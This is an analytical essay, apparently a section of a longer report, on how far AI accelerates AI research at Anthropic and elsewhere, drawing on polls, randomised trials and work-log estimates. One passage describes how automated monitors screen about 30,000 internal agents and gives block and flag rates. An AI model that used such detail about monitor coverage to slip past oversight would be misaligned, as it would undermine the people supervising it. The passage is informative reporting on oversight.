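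The rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew more than 26-fold, because a task counts towards the share only once it reaches AL4. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them up to AL4 within a few months.

Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Using a separate Claude model as the rater helps only if it makes different mistakes from the one that did the investigating. It may also be hard for any model to distinguish AL3 from AL4, because people give much of their direction outside the written record. Asking staff to rate a random sample of their own tasks would show how often they agree with the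 model. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, partly so they can monitor measures like this one.

### Supervision at Anthropic's scale

Anthropic also reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, it would come to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. To compare this with OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, we would need to know how many staff direct the agents, and both companies would have to count waiting agents the same way.

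There are too many agents for people to read everything they do, so automated monitors screen their work. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automated review. That implies a total of between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers through this system.

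These monitors are there to catch dangerous behaviour. It is still mostly up to the researcher who asked for an experiment to judge whether it was sound, so work that Claude leads takes up some of the researcher's time.

Some of the agents' work goes into safety rather than making models more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the share used for AI-driven research. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative.

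### From a share of work to a speedup

Even if we could perfectly measure the share of work led by AI, the same share could be consistent with very different gains in speed. Suppose a team's work took 100 hours of people's time before AI. Claude now leads the tasks that used to take 26 of those hours, collaborates on the tasks that took 64, and plays little part in the tasks that took the other 10.

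| Effect of AI on people's time | Tasks Claude leads | Tasks on which it collaborates | Other tasks | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising takes as long as doing the work | 26 | 64 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Supervising takes a tenth as long, and collaboration saves nothing | 2.6 | 64 | 10 | 76.6 | 1.3 |
| Supervising takes a tenth as long, and collaboration halves the time | 2.6 | 32 | 10 | 44.6 | 2.2 |

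Claude leads 26% of the work in every row, yet the speedup ranges from none to 2.2 times. If the tasks Claude leads took people no time and nothing else changed, the speedup would be only 1.35 times. The larger gain in the last row comes mainly from tasks on which Claude collaborates without leading, which the 26% figure excludes. The table also covers only people's time, and the research might still have to wait for computing power.

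METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from people using AI as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

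Outsiders can't fully check how METR reached these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, since at AL4 a person still supplies the high-level prompt and supervises the result.

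## What technical staff say about their own output

Counts of code and agents don't show how much the same people would have produced without AI. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, as Anthropic and METR both did in early 2026. Typical answers ranged from 1.4 to 4 times as much with AI as without it, depending on who answered and what they were asked.

### Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff

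In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about an early version of Mythos Preview. It reports that the median respondent estimated that they produced around 4 times as much with the model as they would have without any AI.

When Anthropic first published the figure, Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell what question staff had answered. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later release, supplies much of the missing detail. In an informal Slack poll, Anthropic asked staff how much AI had multiplied their output over the past week, compared with having no access to any model. Staff picked the closest of eight answers: 1 (no gain), 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 and above. They were supposed to consider only core team projects that they would have worked on with or without AI. A quick estimate was enough,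 and Anthropic asked anyone who hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview to skip the question.

The figure of 4 is probably a geometric mean, which is how Anthropic's system cards for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 describe it. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so a few huge answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average. The figure could also be a median, but since 4 was not among the options, the median of 130 answers could be exactly 4 only if 65 people chose 3 or less and the other 65 chose 5 or more.

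A geometric mean of about 4 could come from very different sets of answers. The mean would be 3.9 if half the staff had answered 3 and half 5, and 4.5 if half had answered 20 and the other half 1, meaning no gain. Anthropic says only that the spread was wide.

Anthropic expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. Anthropic is more doubtful in the Opus 4.7 card, where it considers the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but is very unsure of the number itself, partly because staff have often moved to different kinds of work as the models have improved.

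### From a person's output to the pace of progress

Even if 4 is right, it doesn't mean Anthropic's models improve 4 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic combined the poll with its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output and arrived at an overall multiplier below 2. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the reported one, though Redwood Research thinks a little over 5 times would be enough if it applied to everything staff do.

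In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit was harder to assign once the full timeline was clear. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated. But if people who work with the model every day can misjudge a single notable result, they can probably also misjudge a week of ordinary work.

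### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran a longer and more careful survey from February to April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, its own staff and their professional networks, and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but using coding agents for only seven months.

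METR asked respondents about the value of their work in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as their last month's. It also asked them to imagine that their team had to replace them with people just like them but without AI, and "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" The third question was what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. METR told respondents to judge value by what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

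The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3. METR also asked respondents to estimate the gain in value for March 2025, March 2026 and March 2027, using the same wording for each year. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for 2025, estimated 2 times for 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for 2027.

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups tended to report larger gains, as did users of Claude Code and Codex. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined.

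### Why workers report more speed than value

METR's researchers expected AI to increase the speed of work more than its value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. They give the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website 30 times faster than by hand. Suppose the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI makes no difference to the other 36. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speedup is 3.9 times. But if the website is barely useful, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI.

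Measuring speed can also understate the benefit of AI when it makes a more valuable task possible, such as an analysis that a researcher would not have known how to do. But a researcher who runs twice as many experiments won't necessarily learn twice as much, because the later ones may only confirm the first.

The wording of Anthropic's poll therefore matters. Anthropic limited the question to projects that staff would have worked on anyway, to try to exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. Uplift on old tasks generally understates the gain in value, so if respondents followed that instruction strictly, their answers should if anything understate it too, and a literal 4 would be remarkable.

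METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI. The instruction makes that mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it covers projects and not the tasks within them. Without AI, a team might have built the same training system but skipped the interactive dashboard, the extra tests and the third rewrite of the data loader. An engineer who includes these when estimating how long the week's work would take without AI will give too high a figure.

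Anthropic's figure of 4 is closer to METR's median for speed than to any of its medians for value, which fits METR's guess. But Anthropic's staff also had a better model than most of METR's respondents, and probably more practice with such tools, so they may have gained more.

METR had expected many cases like the academic's website, so it was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. Perhaps most people haven't changed their work much. Some respondents may also have estimated the time saved and given much the same answer to the questions about value. In METR's experience, people commonly think in terms of speed, and value is harder to estimate.

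### What makes the answers unreliable

Every respondent has to imagine a month of work without AI. Someone who last wrote code by hand in 2024 has to remember how long it took, then adjust for how their projects have changed since. Some can check their memory against old projects, but most probably give a general impression.

The answers to METR's three value questions suggest that many of them are impressions of this kind. Someone who would need two months without AI to match their last month of work should produce about half the value in one month without AI, so answers to the months question and the fraction question should agree. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate and can't always divide a job between them. Redwood Research similarly distinguishes speeding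 up existing staff from hiring more, and considers the extra staff much less useful. METR's respondents did not clearly give higher numbers for copies than for months, and changing the wording was enough to move the median gain from 40% to 100%.

The answers were still broadly consistent, with moderate correlations between the different value questions. METR excluded only 10 of its original 359 respondents for too many anomalies. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that they find the tools valuable. METR considers this weak evidence because it had Claude estimate the salaries and some people named sums larger than their whole pay. Consistent answers can also be wrong if people misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect on their time by 40 percentage points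 on average.

METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. None of the seven clearly supports a tenfold gain in value, though these are the most extreme answers and so are weak evidence about the median.

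Such errors are more likely when people answer quickly. Anthropic asked for a quick estimate, and it suspects that people would give lower answers after discussing the question. It bases this on a separate survey, meant to take ten minutes, in which 18 employees compared Mythos Preview with an entry-level member of technical staff. About 13 thought the model could already manage a day-long task with some ambiguity. Only one thought it could already replace such an employee, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic expects that these numbers would have fallen after a conversation to clarify the questions, as they did for an earlier model. For example, some respondents may not have considered that a replacement would also have to manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week.

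Both surveys may also be biased by who answered. Anthropic's poll was voluntary, and the company told people who had hardly used Mythos Preview to skip it, which left out anyone who had tried the model briefly and gone back to older tools. METR's low response rate leaves even more room for bias. Suppose it emailed 1,000 people, of whom half had doubled their output with AI and half had gained nothing. If 3% of the first group replied and 1% of the second, 15 people would report a doubling and 5 would report no gain. The median answer would be a doubling, even though half of the people emailed gained nothing. METR warns that people who start and finish a long survey may have thought a great deal about AI or have unusual views on it.

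Anthropic's employees were also rating their own employer's product. Many presumably joined because they expected AI to become very capable, and they may more easily remember when Claude solved a hard problem than when they had to undo its work. On the other hand, they know the model and the work better than any outsider. Anthropic also ran the poll internally, partly to compare Mythos Preview with the earlier Opus 4.6, so they had less reason to exaggerate than they would have in public.

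METR's employees may face the opposite pressure, since they work for an organisation known for finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's researchers weakly favour the view that knowing about this finding makes their colleagues' answers more accurate. They also suggest that their colleagues may give the finding too much weight, have a different mix of tasks, or be less able to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. Any of these could explain the low answers, but only the explanation that they are more accurate implies that everyone else is too optimistic.

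### Why surveys are still useful

Frontier developers have not published randomised trials of AI's effect on their own research staff. In such a trial, some staff would have to work without their best tools, and the more AI speeds up their tasks, the more work the company would lose. A poll takes minutes and can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. Staff can also report things that leave few traces in a company's records, such as whether a discussion with Claude changed which experiment they ran.

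A better survey would first define what counts as a gain. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work about 1.55 times as fast without AI, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about this comparison in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is one outsider's impression of what some insiders think, but it suggests that much of the disagreement could be about what the 4 measures.

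Redwood Research would rather survey people who understand the definitions well than a representative sample, and would ideally have a third party ask the questions. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost. They see a whole team's output, so they may notice when a faster engineer's extra work just waits in someone else's queue. But they have less direct knowledge of how long each task takes, and a manager who approved a large AI budget has a reason to think it was well spent.

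Repeated surveys can show the direction of change even when the level is wrong. If everyone overstated their output with AI by half, METR's medians of 1.3 for 2025 and 2 for 2026 would correspond to true values of about 0.87 (a slowdown) and 1.33 (a speedup). The rise between the two years would still be about 54%, as in the reported figures. The comparison works only if people exaggerate by the same factor each time, which they may not do if enthusiasm for AI grows faster than its usefulness.

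The productivity gains reported in Anthropic's surveys have also risen. In an earlier survey, its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and getting a 50% productivity boost, two to three times the figure reported before that. A 50% boost means 1.5 times the output, compared with 4 times in the March 2026 survey. But the two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the difference can't be treated as a growth rate.

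METR asked about all three years in the same words, but respondents gave their answers in one sitting. Someone who knows that AI has improved will give a lower number for the past and a higher one for the future, whether or not they remember their gains in 2025. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then.

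## Randomised trials and estimates from work logs

A randomised trial can measure the effect of AI without asking anyone to imagine a month of work without it. Chance decides which tasks people do with AI, so any difference in how long the tasks take should be due to either AI or luck. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now, and began another that August. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the results hard to interpret. METR has since tried having a language model look at finished work and estimate how long a person would have needed to do it by hand, a method Epoch AI has also used.

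### METR's early-2025 trial

Earlier trials had mostly found large gains on artificial tasks. In the best known, GitHub's researchers asked 95 developers to write a simple web server and found that those with the company's Copilot assistant finished about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI and programming, reports that this two-hour exercise produced the most repeated productivity figure in the material it covers. But a small, standard program is an easy case for AI, because a model's training data probably includes many similar ones.

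Becker, Rush and colleagues tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks they actually wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. If they couldn't, even AI autocomplete was off limits. They recorded their own working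 time, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each task took two hours on average.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for task difficulty because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Without the adjustment, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average.

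Developers had to define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into several. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take, so a study that counted lines would have found a gain where METR found a slowdown.

METR also recorded the developers' screens. With AI allowed, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

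The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors rely on. With only 16 developers, METR couldn't test these explanations separately with any confidence.

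Some of these may not apply to AI research. A researcher who writes a new script to test an idea doesn't have to fit it into a million lines of old code, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects. Models have also become more reliable since the study. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and it doesn't show whether AI slows down a frontier developer's staff today.

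### The gap between belief and performance

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks had actually taken 19% longer, so their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

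The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. One possible explanation is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw that difference directly. Another is that some found working with AI less effort, and work that feels easier may seem quicker. When Davison asked about the cause in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the study's authors, replied that the work "does not fully speak to" it.

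Experts who did not take part made even larger errors. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The gap is a reason to doubt the self-reported gains in later surveys, but it can't be used to correct them. People may misjudge a newer model's effect by a different amount, or even in the other direction, so dividing the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff by 1.5, which gives 2.7, wouldn't be a reliable correction. By October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered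 these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them.

### The follow-up trial

For its second trial, METR brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, some from smaller and newer projects. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. As before, developers described each task before METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it. Many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which could do much more on their own than the early-2025 tools.

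In the table, a negative change in time means tasks took less time with AI. The last column converts this change into a speed, where 1 means no difference.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
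| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both follow-up estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals also include no effect and a modest slowdown. The change from +19% to −18% is large, but only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they may not be typical of the group.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal of how AI now affects productivity. They think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but they base this on conversations with participants and regard the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses stronger wording and describes newer models as causing "material acceleration". That claim depends partly on what developers told METR and on the ways the trial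 probably understated AI's effect, because the intervals alone don't establish it.

### Why the follow-up is unreliable

The main problem was that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants told METR they were torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. If the developers who declined were the ones who gained the most from AI, the average speedup among those who took part would be too low.

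Developers who took part could still withhold individual tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had done so, but METR doesn't know what share of tasks they withheld. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. AI cuts the time on such a task by 90%, so leaving out even a few could make a large difference.

This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, which were hard to write up as tasks but might have benefited more from AI. So the 19% figure may somewhat overstate how much AI slowed developers down.

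METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. For the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a developer randomly assigned to work without AI has to work 18 more hours, which would have earned them $2,700 at the old rate but earns $900 at the new one. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI explain most of the increase in refusals and withheld tasks, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

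Some developers submitted tasks and then left them unfinished when they had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers mostly abandon the longest tasks, the ones they finish without AI will be unusually quick, and AI will seem to save less time than it does.

Coding agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If two tasks occupy the same two hours and the developer records two hours for each, the trial counts four hours of work instead of two and measures half the actual speed. The design allowed for little benefit from running agents in parallel because it randomised and timed tasks one by one.

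Finally, some developers said that AI changed the quality of their work or the kind of task they attempted. For example, they might write more tests or documentation with AI. The direction of this error is less clear, because comparing only times understates AI's benefit if the code was better tested and overstates it if the code was worse.

METR considered the refusals and withheld tasks more serious than the problems with unfinished work, timing and quality. It concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers.

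### How much the missing tasks could hide

An invented example shows how large the bias from withheld tasks could be. Suppose that developers withhold 30% of their tasks and that AI would cut the time these take by 70%. On the tasks they submit, AI cuts the time by 4%, which is METR's estimate for the new developers. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true average cut is:

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 70% = 23.8%

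If the measured cut is 4%, the true cut would therefore be about 24%. The developers would be working about 1.31 times as fast with AI, compared with the 1.04 times that the trial found. This result depends heavily on the two invented numbers, as the table shows.

| Share of tasks withheld | True cut if AI saves 30% on them | If it saves 50% | If it saves 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 9% | 11% |
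| 30% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 17% | 27% | 37% |

The bias is larger if developers mainly withhold long tasks. If withheld tasks would take three times as long by hand as submitted ones, withholding 30% of all tasks would hide a true cut in time of about 41%. But METR believes the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off its estimates can be.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of this bias in the data METR released. Across all developers in the follow-up, AI cut task time by 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most had a 25% cut. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains,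 which gave an overall cut of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, and warned that no such adjustment can truly correct for data nobody collected.

The tasks that developers submitted show much smaller savings than the 70% in the example, even where people expected AI to help. Developers may have withheld tasks very different from the ones they submitted, as the comparison of 2 hours with 20 suggests. Or they may have overestimated how much time AI would save on the withheld tasks, just as developers overestimated its savings in the first trial. METR can't tell which, because nobody did the withheld tasks under both conditions.

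### Other ways to run a trial

METR has proposed several ways to reduce these problems. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, so that people would tolerate working without AI. It could also give everyone a fixed task, so that they couldn't choose which to submit. But researchers would then have to pick tasks that represent real work, and they would lose the first trial's main advantage, which was that developers brought their own tasks.

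A trial could instead randomise people rather than tasks, so that each developer uses AI either for everything or not at all. Developers would then no longer withhold tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. But more people might refuse to join if they could lose AI completely, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect because developers differ so much in speed. With 57 developers, METR would be comparing two groups of about 28, and a few unusually fast people in either group could change the result.

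METR has since published its survey of technical workers and its analysis of how AI changes people's choice of tasks, but neither was randomised. A small trial by other researchers comes closer to research work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, in a random order and with a three-hour limit per attempt.

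This design avoids withheld tasks because the researchers chose the papers, but the trial included only 50 attempts. Its three-hour limit could also hide large gains. If a paper takes one hour with an agent and would take ten without, the trial would record at most three hours for the attempt without the agent. The researchers studied how agents change the process of reproducing a paper and did not set out to check the final answers, so a faster attempt wasn't necessarily a better one. Reproducing a published result also leaves out the choice of what to investigate.

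*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) was a pilot study of AI researchers, but it had no control group. Twelve applied AI researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, and all of them could use AI. The pilot could show how researchers divide work with AI, but not how much they would have achieved without it.

A comparison group may already be hard to find at an AI developer. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building an AI system of that name, analyses task records from 56 people who worked on it. Of the 739 tasks with a clear answer about AI use, 713 involved AI and 26 did not. People presumably had a reason for not using AI on those 26, so comparing them with the rest would be a poor measure of AI's effect.

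The team instead asked people how long their part of each task would have taken without AI, with the same scope and quality. Respondents could also say it would have been impossible, which is sensible for some tasks. But that makes the time saved infinite, so one such answer would make an average meaningless.

### Estimating the time from transcripts

Because trials have become so difficult, Amy Deng, a METR researcher, tried using records that agents create anyway to estimate the time saved. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts while keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer familiar with the context would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI.

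METR told the judge to ignore failed or abandoned work and tasks that exist only because of the agents, such as configuring them. To estimate how long staff spent, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was running several agents.

Suppose someone typed messages in 18 ten-minute windows in a day, which comes to three hours. If the judge thinks the finished work would have taken 12 hours by hand, the time savings factor is 12/3, or 4.

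The actual factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and about 1.5. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, which would support the criticism that METR's trials miss some of AI's benefit. But this was one person with an unusual way of working, so the high factor could have another cause.

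METR calls each factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the person was. One reason is that the transcripts cover only the work people gave to Claude Code, presumably because they expected it to help. Another is that AI leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR asked one staff member about eight pull requests and found that 3.5 of them were work this person wouldn't have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time. If the same share of the 12-hour example were extra work with no value, only about 6.4 hours would count, and the factor would fall from 4 to about 2.1.

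The judge's estimates may also be wrong. METR compared them with 34 human estimates. Four staff members made 26 of these from their own transcripts, and another made the remaining 8 after seeing only the resulting code changes and issues. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones. The two sets correlated strongly (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but the judge's were longer in most cases. A twofold or threefold error makes it harder to distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 4 than from a factor of 13.

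METR staff who estimated their own time savings over a few days all gave lower figures than the judge's central estimates. This suggests that replacing people's guesses with a model's doesn't automatically remove the bias towards large gains. People's estimates were far too high in the early-2025 trial, and the lower figures here don't show that METR's staff had become good at estimating, since both they and the judge could be too optimistic.

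The ten-minute windows introduce another error. If someone types one message and spends the next half hour reading the result, METR counts ten minutes instead of thirty, which makes the factor too high. A message that takes a few seconds also counts as ten minutes, which makes the factor too low. As a next step, METR suggests running the method alongside a randomised trial to see how well the two agree, which might improve the method.

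A similar problem affects attempts to scale up from transcripts to the whole economy. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) examines an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that using the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for these by 80%, making them five times as fast. They got the 17% by multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5.

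The calculation assumes that the fivefold speedup applies to all the work in each category. But someone whose job includes writing memos may ask Claude only for the ones it can write quickly, and write the difficult ones without it. The conversations with Claude would then show a fivefold speedup even though memo writing overall had become only slightly faster. A frontier developer that estimates its own gains from agent transcripts could make the same mistake.

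### Epoch's study of Codex

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to study people who build AI tools. Much of the code for OpenAI's Codex is public, so Epoch could analyse 7,524 pull requests merged into the Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It focused on 41 core contributors, whom it identified by their permission to change the code.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the description of each pull request and a sample of the changes. Each then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to make exactly the same change. Epoch took the median estimate, divided it evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

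Epoch then looked for days with work that it estimated would take at least 24 hours by hand. Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, so such days suggest that AI helped, even though Epoch doesn't know how long anyone worked. If the estimate is right and the person worked for eight hours, they were at least three times as fast that day as they would have been by hand.

| Period | Person-days | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
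|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch mainly compares 2.0% in the first period with 8.2% in the last. But the first figure represents only two days, from a period that began when the repository opened in mid-April. The share stayed at or below 1% for the rest of 2025 and then rose quickly in 2026, so the increase is larger and more recent than this comparison suggests. Even in the last period, about three quarters of days had less than 12 hours of estimated work.

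These results depend on the models' estimates being roughly right. The three models largely agreed on which pull requests were bigger, but for a typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were all double the true figure, a day with 24 hours of estimated work would contain 12 hours of work, which a person could manage in a long day without AI. With a constant error, there would still be a rise over time, but its meaning would change.

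Epoch tested whether the models' estimates would change if they had more time to reason. For 20 pull requests, the extra time changed the median estimate by about 10% and moved only one pull request into a different category. Giving the models the full set of changes and tools to read files made almost no further difference. These tests show that the estimates are fairly stable, but not that they are accurate, because Epoch didn't compare them with human estimates. Deng's comparison doesn't show that they are accurate either, because her judge read whole transcripts, while Epoch's models read only the finished code and its description.

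Epoch also had to use the dates attached to people's code to infer when they worked. If an engineer spends a week on a change and saves it all on Friday, the whole week's work will appear to have been done that day. The contributors would also have built less, or something simpler, without AI. For these reasons, Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. The figures also cover work on a coding tool, and AI may help more or less with finding better ways to train a model.

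### Comparing companies as they adopt AI

Work logs can also provide evidence without anyone estimating how long tasks would take without AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of coding, project tasks and calendar events from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare them much as He and colleagues compared developers within one company. This method avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, but it provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial because companies choose when to adopt.

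Chen and Stratton found that coding assistants and agents both made people more productive at coding, but that the companies' software output didn't increase by as much. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. METR's trials measured only the time of the developer doing the task, so they would have missed any extra time a colleague spent reviewing the work.

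## Tests in which AI carries out research tasks

Trials and work logs measure people who use AI. Researchers have also given AI agents whole research tasks and graded the results, which shows what AI can do with little human help.

Agents have done much better in tests where people set the goal in advance than in open-ended tests. In a fixed-goal test, people choose a number, such as a program's running time, and the agent tries to improve it. In an open-ended test, the agent gets a question and has to work out what evidence would answer it, so an expert must judge the result.

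### Making training code faster

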